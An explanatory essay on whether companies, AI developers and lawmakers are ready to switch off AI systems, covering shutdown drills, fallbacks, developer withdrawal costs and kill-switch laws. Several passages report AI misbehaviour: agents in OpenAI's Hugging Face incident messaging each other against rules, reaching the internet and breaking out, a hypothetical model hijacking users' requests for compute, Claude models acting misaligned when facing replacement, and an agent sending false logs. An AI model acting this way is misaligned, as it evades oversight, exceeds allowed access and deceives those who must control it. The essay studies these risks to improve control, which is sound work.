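The break-even rule uses both cost figures. After the first drill, a 40-hour shutdown would cost $60,000 + 40 × $9,000 = $420,000, so with $20 million at stake the break-even probability is 2.1%. It falls to 1% only at the fourth drill, when the same shutdown would cost $200,000, though the retailer may have believed it was already prepared enough to act at 1%.

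A fall in the number of hidden dependencies found is harder to interpret, because there may be fewer of them or the organisers may have repeated a drill that everyone had learned to pass. Changing the drill's day, length and participants helps to show which explanation is right. Leach suggests that a company with many agents also report to its board the percentage of critical agents that have a tested fallback and how long it takes to restore output that someone has checked.

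### How often to drill

Between drills, faults build up in a fallback that nobody uses. Suppose they arise at random at a rate of *λ* a year, any one of them is enough to break the fallback, and each drill finds and fixes them all. At a time *s* after a drill, the chance that the fallback is broken is 1 − e^(−*λs*). Averaged over the whole interval *T* between drills, the chance is

1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*).

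When *T* is short, this is close to *λT* / 2. The chance that a fault arises during the interval is about *λT*, and a fault that arises is present for half the interval on average.

Drilling more often costs more money but leaves the fallback broken for less time. Let *c* be the cost of a drill, *r* the number of real shutdowns a year and *D* the extra loss if the fallback fails during one. Drills cost *c* / *T* a year, and broken fallbacks cost about *r* × *D* × *λT* / 2. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

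*T* = √(2*c* / (*rDλ*)).

For the retailer, *D* is $1.8 million, because an unprepared shutdown costs $2 million and a prepared one costs $200,000. If each drill costs $20,000, and there is one real shutdown every two years and one fault a year, *T* is 0.21 years, or about 11 weeks.

| Interval | Average chance that the fallback is broken | Drills, per year | Expected loss from broken fallbacks, per year | Total |
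|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 37% | $20,000 | $331,000 | $351,000 |
| Quarterly | 12% | $80,000 | $104,000 | $184,000 |
| Monthly | 4% | $240,000 | $36,000 | $276,000 |

Any interval between two and four months costs between $183,000 and $195,000 a year, so the retailer doesn't need exact figures. Because the formula takes a square root, a wrong estimate also has less effect on the best interval. If real shutdowns come every ten years instead of every two, the best interval lengthens only from 11 weeks to about 25.

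At first the retailer can only guess *λ*, but it will soon be able to correct the guess using its drill results. If three of the first four quarterly drills find the fallback broken, the true rate is probably closer to five a year than one, and the retailer should drill roughly every five weeks until the rate falls. A real pause counts as a drill if someone fixes the problems it reveals. A major change, such as a new model or a new power for the agent, is a good reason to hold a drill early.

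#### Valves in a chemical plant

Process engineers have long used the same calculation for emergency shutdown valves. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. A valve in such a system may stand open for years and then have to close within seconds. It can seize up in the meantime, and nobody will know until they try to close it. Engineers therefore run proof tests, closing the valve at set intervals, and estimate its average chance of failure as *λT* / 2.

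A valve that develops such a fault once in 50 years on average, and is tested every year, has about a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the retailer's fallback develops one fault a year, the retailer would have to drill every week to get the same 1% chance. Engineers can also draw on records of many similar valves, whereas a company's AI fallback is unlike anyone else's and changes whenever the company's products do.

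Closing a valve completely may stop production, so many plants move it only part of the way between full tests. This partial-stroke test reveals a stuck valve, but not one that moves freely and fails to seal. On Piper Alpha, the valve on the oil line had apparently failed to close tightly, a fault that a partial test can miss.

A drill on a small share of work has the same weakness. Suppose small drills can find 60% of the faults in the retailer's fallback and only a full shutdown can find the rest. With a small drill every quarter and a full one every year, the fallback is broken about 23% of the time, compared with 37% with only the yearly full drill and 12% with a full drill every quarter.

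### Experiments that make AI agents fail

Researchers have begun to apply chaos engineering to AI agents themselves. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a doctoral project that would cause agent failures and communication delays in controlled conditions. The paper contains no experimental results, but several groups published some in 2026.

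Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put a program between agents and the tools they used. It returned errors, altered answers, delayed them or never replied, in proportions taken from fault reports on public software projects. Across 25 tasks, with two models and three kinds of agent software, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Most runs still finished, but with worse results, so counting completed tasks would have hidden much of the damage. Public fault reports contain unusually many permanent failures, so Iannillo and colleagues treat their mixture as a stress test, not a forecast for ordinary use.

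Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, rising to 76.2% when only part of a message was missing. The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, mainly because they could often get the missing evidence by another route. Agents in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

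Most of these experiments keep the agent running and break something around it, while a shutdown drill removes the agent. The experiments matter most to a company whose agents depend on one another. If the retailer stops its refund agent, the delivery agent may keep working with incomplete information and raise no error. Someone should therefore read the remaining agents' output during the drill.

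*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while an agent that reflected on its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the records of 275 runs, most of which contained one of ten kinds of fault. The best model named the right kind 24.8% of the time, so a company shouldn't plan a short shutdown on the assumption that another AI will find the fault quickly.

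### Can a drill mislead?

A drill that costs $20,000 is a waste of money for a minor feature. If a failed fallback for the review summaries would cost the retailer $5,000, and a real shutdown happens every two years, never drilling costs at most $2,500 a year. Someone can instead turn the summaries off for ten minutes after each major release and see whether the page still loads.

For an important system, the greater danger may be that managers stage the drill to look good. They can choose a quiet day, bring in their best staff and delay difficult cases until afterwards. Someone outside the department should pick the date, and the organisers should check whether unusually few messages arrived or staff deferred unusually many. Rewarding teams for the faults they find also helps, because managers whose bonuses depend on passing will soon make the drill easy to pass.

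Even a drill passed honestly can also create false confidence. A fallback that fails half the time would still pass four drills in a row about one time in 16. Cloudflare's engineers had used their kill switch successfully many times, but none of those uses had tested the case that failed. A drill report should therefore list which conditions the team has tried and which it hasn't. Someone facing an alarm on Saturday night learns more from "Staff handled 600 ordinary cases on a weekday morning" than from "passed".

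Drills can also harm customers, because the retailer's staff may give a wrong answer that the agent would have got right. The organisers can leave urgent cases with the agent in the early drills, tell customers that replies may be slow, and check every refund decision afterwards. But nobody learns whether the staff can handle urgent cases if the agent always keeps them, so a later drill has to include some, with an experienced colleague checking each answer before it goes out.

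### When switching off is too dangerous

A drill is riskier when the AI component helps to send ambulances to emergencies. If the staff aren't ready, even a half-hour drill could kill someone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that stopping a system on which essential services depend may create a greater hazard than the one it removes.

The ambulance service could start by giving its dispatchers last month's calls in a simulator and comparing their choices with what happened. Next, the dispatchers could send out real ambulances in one district while the AI runs out of their sight. A supervisor would compare their choices with the AI's and step in if a choice looked dangerous. The service could then switch the AI off for an hour at the quietest time of the week, with extra dispatchers on duty and the AI ready to return within seconds. Chemical plants similarly save their full valve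 tests for planned maintenance stops.

If the fallback does too badly in the simulator for the service to go on to the real hour, the service has learned that it couldn't safely act on a warning about the AI either. It should hire and train dispatchers until the simulator results improve, and avoid giving the AI more of the work until then.

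## Are AI developers ready to switch off their own models?

A developer's readiness to switch off its model matters more than that of any one company that uses it, because the developer can stop the model for thousands of companies at once and may be the first to learn of a fault that they all share. But the developer also has much more to lose than a retailer that inconveniences its customers by stopping its customer-service agent. For example, the developer would lose a tool that its own staff use every day.

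### What a developer loses by withdrawing a model

Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day, and the developer withdraws it for ten days after a warning. Most customers switch to the developer's older model, which brings in 70% as much. These figures are invented.

| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fees while the model is off | 30% of $20 million a day, for 10 days | $60 million |
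| Customers who leave for good | 2% of a year's $7.3 billion | $146 million in the first year |
| Slower work inside the company | 3,000 staff who cost $2,000 a day each and get a third less done, for 10 days | $20 million |
| Total | | $226 million |

If the possible harm is $10 billion and a withdrawal would prevent all of it, the break-even probability is about 2.3%.

Most of the loss comes from customers who leave because a rival sells something similar. If every developer with a comparable model withdrew it in the same week, those customers would have nowhere to go, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.8%. Rivals also reduce the amount of harm a withdrawal prevents. If half of the harm would happen anyway because attackers would turn to another company's model, *e* is 0.5 and the break-even probability for a developer acting alone rises to 4.5%. That developer may therefore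 need a warning more than five times as likely to be right as it would need if its competitors acted too.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the loss, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Each would pay into a fund that covers part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules against free riding. Someone would also have to decide whether a withdrawal had been necessary, and rival developers would have a conflict of interest because they would be helping to pay for it.

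The slowdown in the company's own work is the hardest effect to estimate. Developers use their own models for programming and research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this use as a risk in its own right. Anthropic expects the risk of AI sabotage to arise first in systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could influence how the company trains its successor and what evidence the company sees about its safety. A developer could measure its dependence on a model by withholding it from a random half of its teams for a day. It would have to set the day's tasks beforehand so that nobody could postpone the difficult ones.

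Taking a model off the market doesn't end this internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, and most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A developer therefore needs an off switch for its own staff and experiments as well as for customers. The internal switch may be harder to use, because the people investigating a fault may normally rely on the model to read logs and analyse test results. Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could then manipulate the evidence. A developer should have an older model or another company's model ready for investigations, along with people who can check its work.

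### A plan for pulling a model

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to a dangerous model into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation includes deciding what evidence will trigger which response. In one example, someone uses the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to approved customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

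The developer also has to decide who may act. Some responses should be automatic, because a person would be too slow. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For other decisions, a company can give many people the authority to stop. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to halt work on the production line.

O'Brien and colleagues invent an incident to show how this might work. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests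 to gain computing power.

The leader could do this only because the company had already given them the authority. The manager of the Claymore platform was awake and had a working switch, but waited for a superior's order. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group has a fast track for urgent risks, but the arrangement still suits a planned launch better than a model that misbehaves at 5 a.m.

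Much of the preparation concerns customers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on a fallback with every customer whose service could endanger people if it stopped, and to require one in the contract. Those customers should also be the first to hear when a model goes down. Contracts can promise refunds or credits, but any uptime guarantee should exclude emergencies. Otherwise the developer may bring back a dangerous model to avoid penalties.

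O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that customers may sign such a contract and still prepare badly. A developer could check by asking for the results of the customer's last shutdown drill. For some uses, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback. The plan also doesn't cover models that anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw copies that other people already have.

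### What developers have adopted

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has a written response plan for AI safety incidents, with procedures for judging their severity, alerting the right teams and finding the cause. The plan's public outline doesn't give a threshold for withdrawing a model from customers or describe any fallback for them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

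Anthropic regularly retires old models to make room for new ones, on planned dates that it publishes in *Model deprecations*. Of five models whose retirement it announced between October 2025 and September 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days' notice for four and 114 days' notice for the other. On 30 September 2026, for example, it told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would retire the model on 30 November.

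Each retirement tests whether customers can change models in about two months, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so overnight, as Fable 5's users had to. A developer could find out by switching the old model off for an hour once or twice during the notice period and seeing which customers' services fail, much as Google does when it blocks its test servers every quarter. The customers would soon lose the model anyway, so the test would only bring forward some of the trouble.

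### Promises to stop

A developer can also pause work on its next model. Pausing mainly causes delay, while withdrawing a model drives away customers, but in both cases the developer gives something up because of a danger that may not be real.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also said it would manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own.

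Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls that update the most significant to the policy so far. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on its rivals, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

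Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself. I would put the disagreement in terms of *e*.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would prevent little harm, and the invented figures above show how much that can matter. But a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to believe this. The old promise was useful partly because it left less room for such a judgement when a pause would hurt the company.

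OpenAI had made a similar allowance in 2025. It may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The rule is firmer for "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's highest category, which include breaking into many well-defended systems through unknown flaws without human help. OpenAI must halt further development of a model with such capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

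That rule became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The same month, it disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this pause was narrower than the word "pause" implies, although OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident at the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule alone would have halted any training. OpenAI also decides for itself which safeguards are adequate, and therefore when a halt can end.

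### Promises to rehearse

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run safety drills at least once a year. It wanted them to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how its response would stand up to the pressures of its own business and culture, which most software drills leave out.

OpenAI "deprioritized" the drills in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said it was turning to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards, and to assessing how well the safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

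A yearly shutdown drill and red-teaming can't replace each other. Testers who get past a filter learn that the filter is weak, but not whether anyone would take a profitable model off the market that night or how long it would take to warn a hospital that uses it.

After an outage in June 2025, OpenAI planned regular disaster recovery drills, in which staff practise restoring a service quickly. A company could become very good at this without ever practising the decision to keep a service off.

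Anthropic, too, promised in a later version of its policy to run exercises for incident scenarios. Outsiders can learn little from either company's promise unless the company publishes what happened in an exercise, including how long the decision took and which customers had no fallback.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal server, although the agents were supposed to work separately. In late May a team noticed such messages and saw that agents had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the messages, so staff rebuilt the server and restarted the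 tests. Within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

A better off switch would not have helped in those weeks, because the people who could have used it didn't know they had a reason to. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

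The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards makes a pause the default response to the most severe alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors may take up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after detecting something, so an agent could carry on for an hour. The rule covers training runs and tests inside the company, so a false alarm delays some research but doesn't interrupt any customer's business.

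Making the pause the default can have a large effect. Suppose that two of every 24 alarms are real, as with the imaginary monitor described earlier, and that staff can settle half of the real alarms and half of the false ones within 30 minutes. If they pause only when they have confirmed a danger, they stop one dangerous run and leave the other going. If they pause unless they have ruled the danger out, they stop both dangerous runs and 11 harmless ones. The second default adds 12 pauses and prevents one more harm, so it is worthwhile if those 12 pauses together do less damage than that one harm would.

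The default also shifts much of the fear of blame among staff on duty from stopping the run to continuing it. The company has already accepted the lost time, and anyone who leaves the run going has to explain why the alarm was false.

Commercial pressure can still lead staff to dismiss an alarm in the 29th minute because a deadline is close, or lead a manager to narrow the definition of a severe alert until very few qualify. OpenAI could look for both problems by having another team recheck a sample of dismissed and downgraded alarms.

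OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Nobody would then need the courage to order a shutdown, but the system would also act on every false alarm above its threshold. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering a model's output, and a high one for a shutdown. Automatic shutdown also can't respond to behaviour that the monitors miss, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show accurately what it is trying to do. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched.

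### Keeping retired models

People will find it easier to order a withdrawal if they can reverse it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the promise in full in *On model weight preservation*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had seen nothing comparable at other AI companies.

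Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* cites, as one reason for the commitments, tests in which some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

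A developer that deleted a model after a false alarm would have to train it again. If it kept the weights, it would pay for storage but could restart the model, losing only the time offline. Customers can't use a stored model, though, until the developer runs it again. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number, and it has said only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again. Customers who suddenly lose a model need an older one that is already running, as Fable 5's users had.

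The promise also conflicts with destroying the model, the most extreme measure that O'Brien and colleagues list. In 2023 Anthropic warned that merely possessing a sufficiently dangerous model is risky, because someone could steal it or it could escape. If Anthropic ever had such a model, it would have to either break its promise or guard the weights indefinitely.

### Would a developer act without being forced?

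Developers have shown they can switch models off quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 under a government directive and OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's training pause is stronger evidence that developers are willing to stop, because the company chose it and reports significant costs and delays. According to eWeek, Sam Altman said at the time that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

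A sceptic can answer that no developer in these cases gave up a popular product over a danger that might not have been real. OpenAI paused training only after its models had broken into another company, and OpenAI's customers kept their existing products. Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide about Fable 5 and left the model on.

The best counterexample is probably OpenAI's reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. No government ordered it, and the product had an enormous number of users. But the previous version was ready and did nearly the same job, so users lost little. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI also voluntarily withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Users lost little in that case either.

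These cases fit the break-even rule better than the idea that companies are simply responsible or greedy. They suggest that a developer will switch off a model on its own initiative when a good substitute is available, but they don't show what it would do without one. A developer could make itself less likely to end up with a model it can't replace by withdrawing its newest model for a day, first from its own staff and then from customers who volunteer, and publishing what stopped working.

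## What do laws and standards require?

Lawmakers could require developers to hold trial withdrawals like that one, but most laws and bills about stopping AI deal only with the off switch. Few require a fallback, and fewer require anyone to test one. The strictest such requirements are in European financial law, and they cover AI only because they apply to financial companies' computer systems in general.

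### A stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery can also be classed as high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Suppliers must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

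As of 5 December 2026, nobody has to comply yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the Act's stop-button requirement only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must meet it by August 2030. A company that buys a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and barely changes it may therefore never get a stop button for it. By 2035, the company will have relied on that system for longer than on anything it bought later, so the exemption may cover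 some of the systems that are hardest to switch off.

Even when Article 14 applies, halting "in a safe state" is a narrow requirement. A cutting machine is in a safe state once its blade stops, but ambulance dispatch software, which the Act also lists as high-risk, can halt without any error while callers wait for help. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be ready to answer those calls. Article 15 lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but suppliers may choose another.

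Article 26 has more bearing on whether anyone would press the button. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A night supervisor who has to phone a director before stopping anything arguably lacks the required authority. These duties also start in December 2027 at the earliest.

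An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it and seeing whether the system stops, but checking the person who must use it is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that overseers must also understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and decide when to override it. Finding out whether a tired supervisor would notice a problem and press the button takes something very much like a shutdown drill, which Article 14 doesn't mention.

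The retailer's customer-service agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

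The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a company only if it offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. The bill would not cover the retailer, but it might well cover the developer of the retailer's model.

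| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Stopping the model from answering, cutting off users, suspending an account or a pattern of use, shutting the system down | Companies must be able to do all of these |
| Serious incidents | Companies must report them within 15 days |
| Throttling, restricting capabilities, moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version | The department must consider requiring the ability to do these |
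| Disruption to critical infrastructure | The department must consider the risk |
| Standards for carrying out a shutdown | The department must publish them, but companies may ignore them |
| Shutdown drills | Nothing |

Only the provision on moving dependent work deals with fallbacks, and the department could consider it and then do nothing. Even if the department required it, the duty would fall on the developer, which can keep last year's model running for its customers but can't keep 50 trained people on staff at an energy supplier.

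The department could order a company to slow or stop a system only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That could be unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It could also be a system hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend, even if it has done no harm yet. Under the break-even rule, a 5% chance of a large enough harm can justify a shutdown, but an official could not order the company to slow or stop the system on that basis without an incident.

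The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face incident and to the government's "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5. The bill's emergency power probably would not have covered either. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI's agents began their break-in during a test, using an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped. With Fable 5, Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model acting on its own goals.

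#### Fines for having no switch and for not using it

A company without the required abilities would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. Building a switch would surely cost less, so the fine gives companies a strong reason to have one.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The invented developer in the previous section would lose $226 million by withdrawing its model for ten days, but would be fined at most $200 million for defying the order for that long. Defiance would also risk a lawsuit from the Attorney General and a good deal of public anger, so the developer would probably obey. But the fine alone might not persuade a company that considered only money, and larger developers would lose more than this one by withdrawing a model.

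### Other proposals from September 2026

Two more bills followed in the House. According to McEachran, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for controlling AI agents, and Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a model before release is far less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet, but officials would also know less about its dangers, which is another case of Collingridge's dilemma.

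The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US". In the break-even rule, this is an argument about *e*, since a British switch would prevent little harm from a system running in America. It is a weaker argument against fallbacks, because a British hospital that has to stop using an American model needs another way to do the work, whoever controls the switch.

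### Tested fallbacks in finance

Financial regulators faced runaway software long before the current AI agents existed. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their unexecuted orders at every trading venue at once. Compliance staff must at all times be able to reach someone with access to it.

The same rules also require a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. It must test its continuity arrangements every year. A firm that followed these rules would be much better prepared than Knight Capital was in 2012, and its preparation would cover the switch, the fallback and the changeover together. Trading is an unusually easy case, though, because cancelling an unfilled order doesn't leave customers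 without a service, and a firm can usually stop trading for an afternoon.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. A company that relies on an outside computing service for a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan the transfer and test the plan "sufficiently". Companies must also test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include switching to backup systems in those tests.

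DORA defines computing services broadly enough that a rented AI model would almost certainly count, though the law isn't about AI. Fraud detection is probably a critical function, in which case a bank that rents a model for it should already have a tested way to manage without that supplier.

This still falls short of a shutdown drill. An exit plan may allow months for the move, as the Pentagon did with Claude, so a bank could pass a test of its plan without being able to stop the model at short notice. Moving to backup computers doesn't help if they run the same faulty model. Supervisors could close much of this gap without a new law by asking banks to add a scenario to their yearly tests in which a critical AI model must be switched off within an hour and stay off for a week.

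### Power stations, waterworks and Montana

An early version of Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 included a testing requirement that was later dropped. That version covered critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. The deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback for running the facility without the AI every year.

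The enacted law keeps only a requirement that the deployer write a reasonable risk management policy after the system is in use. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal rules is enough to meet the requirement. Some descriptions of the Act still include a shutdown requirement, but the enacted version has none.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from 2023, recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that people know who is responsible for using them. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests reviewing plans for backup systems and working out what else a deactivation would affect. That is close to the list of hidden dependencies that a drill starts with. But the framework is voluntary, and a deployer in Montana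 only has to consider it.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published more specific joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They advised operators to keep people in charge of important decisions, make sure AI can fail without disrupting critical work, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Switching off AI would be much less disruptive for an operator that followed this advice fully, but no law requires operators to follow it.

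### Cutting the power, and deciding when

If nobody inside a company will stop a dangerous AI system, the authorities might try to. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps of increasing severity: monitoring the system, disconnecting its accounts, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, cutting the centre's network links and cutting its electricity. Cutting the electricity is the least precise step and the costliest. It may also fail if the data centre has on-site generators. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

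The obstacles to unplugging a rogue AI are mainly legal. Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still consider a court order the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system rather than how to carry out that decision.

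Their main example shows how much the AI Kill Switch Act would leave out. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the firm's copy, and although the firm could stop it, the bill would not cover the firm because it would earn too little.

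Colgan and colleagues write that the earlier steps might fail if, for example, commercial reasons make a developer unwilling to act or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Better electricity law would address neither problem, but a good fallback would help with both.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the objection is stronger on the other two points. "Shut down such technology" could mean one faulty agent or a model that thousands of companies use, and the bill lets the Secretary choose, requiring only that the choice be proportionate.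 The definition of a covered incident includes a system pursuing an unintended goal, which might also describe a customer-service agent that tries too hard to end conversations quickly.

### Which rules make switching off cheaper?

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Off switch | Fallback | Regular testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
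| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Yes | Only for the department to consider | No |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | In force | Yes | Yes | Yearly |
| DORA | In force | No | Yes, for critical functions | Yes |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | No | No | No |
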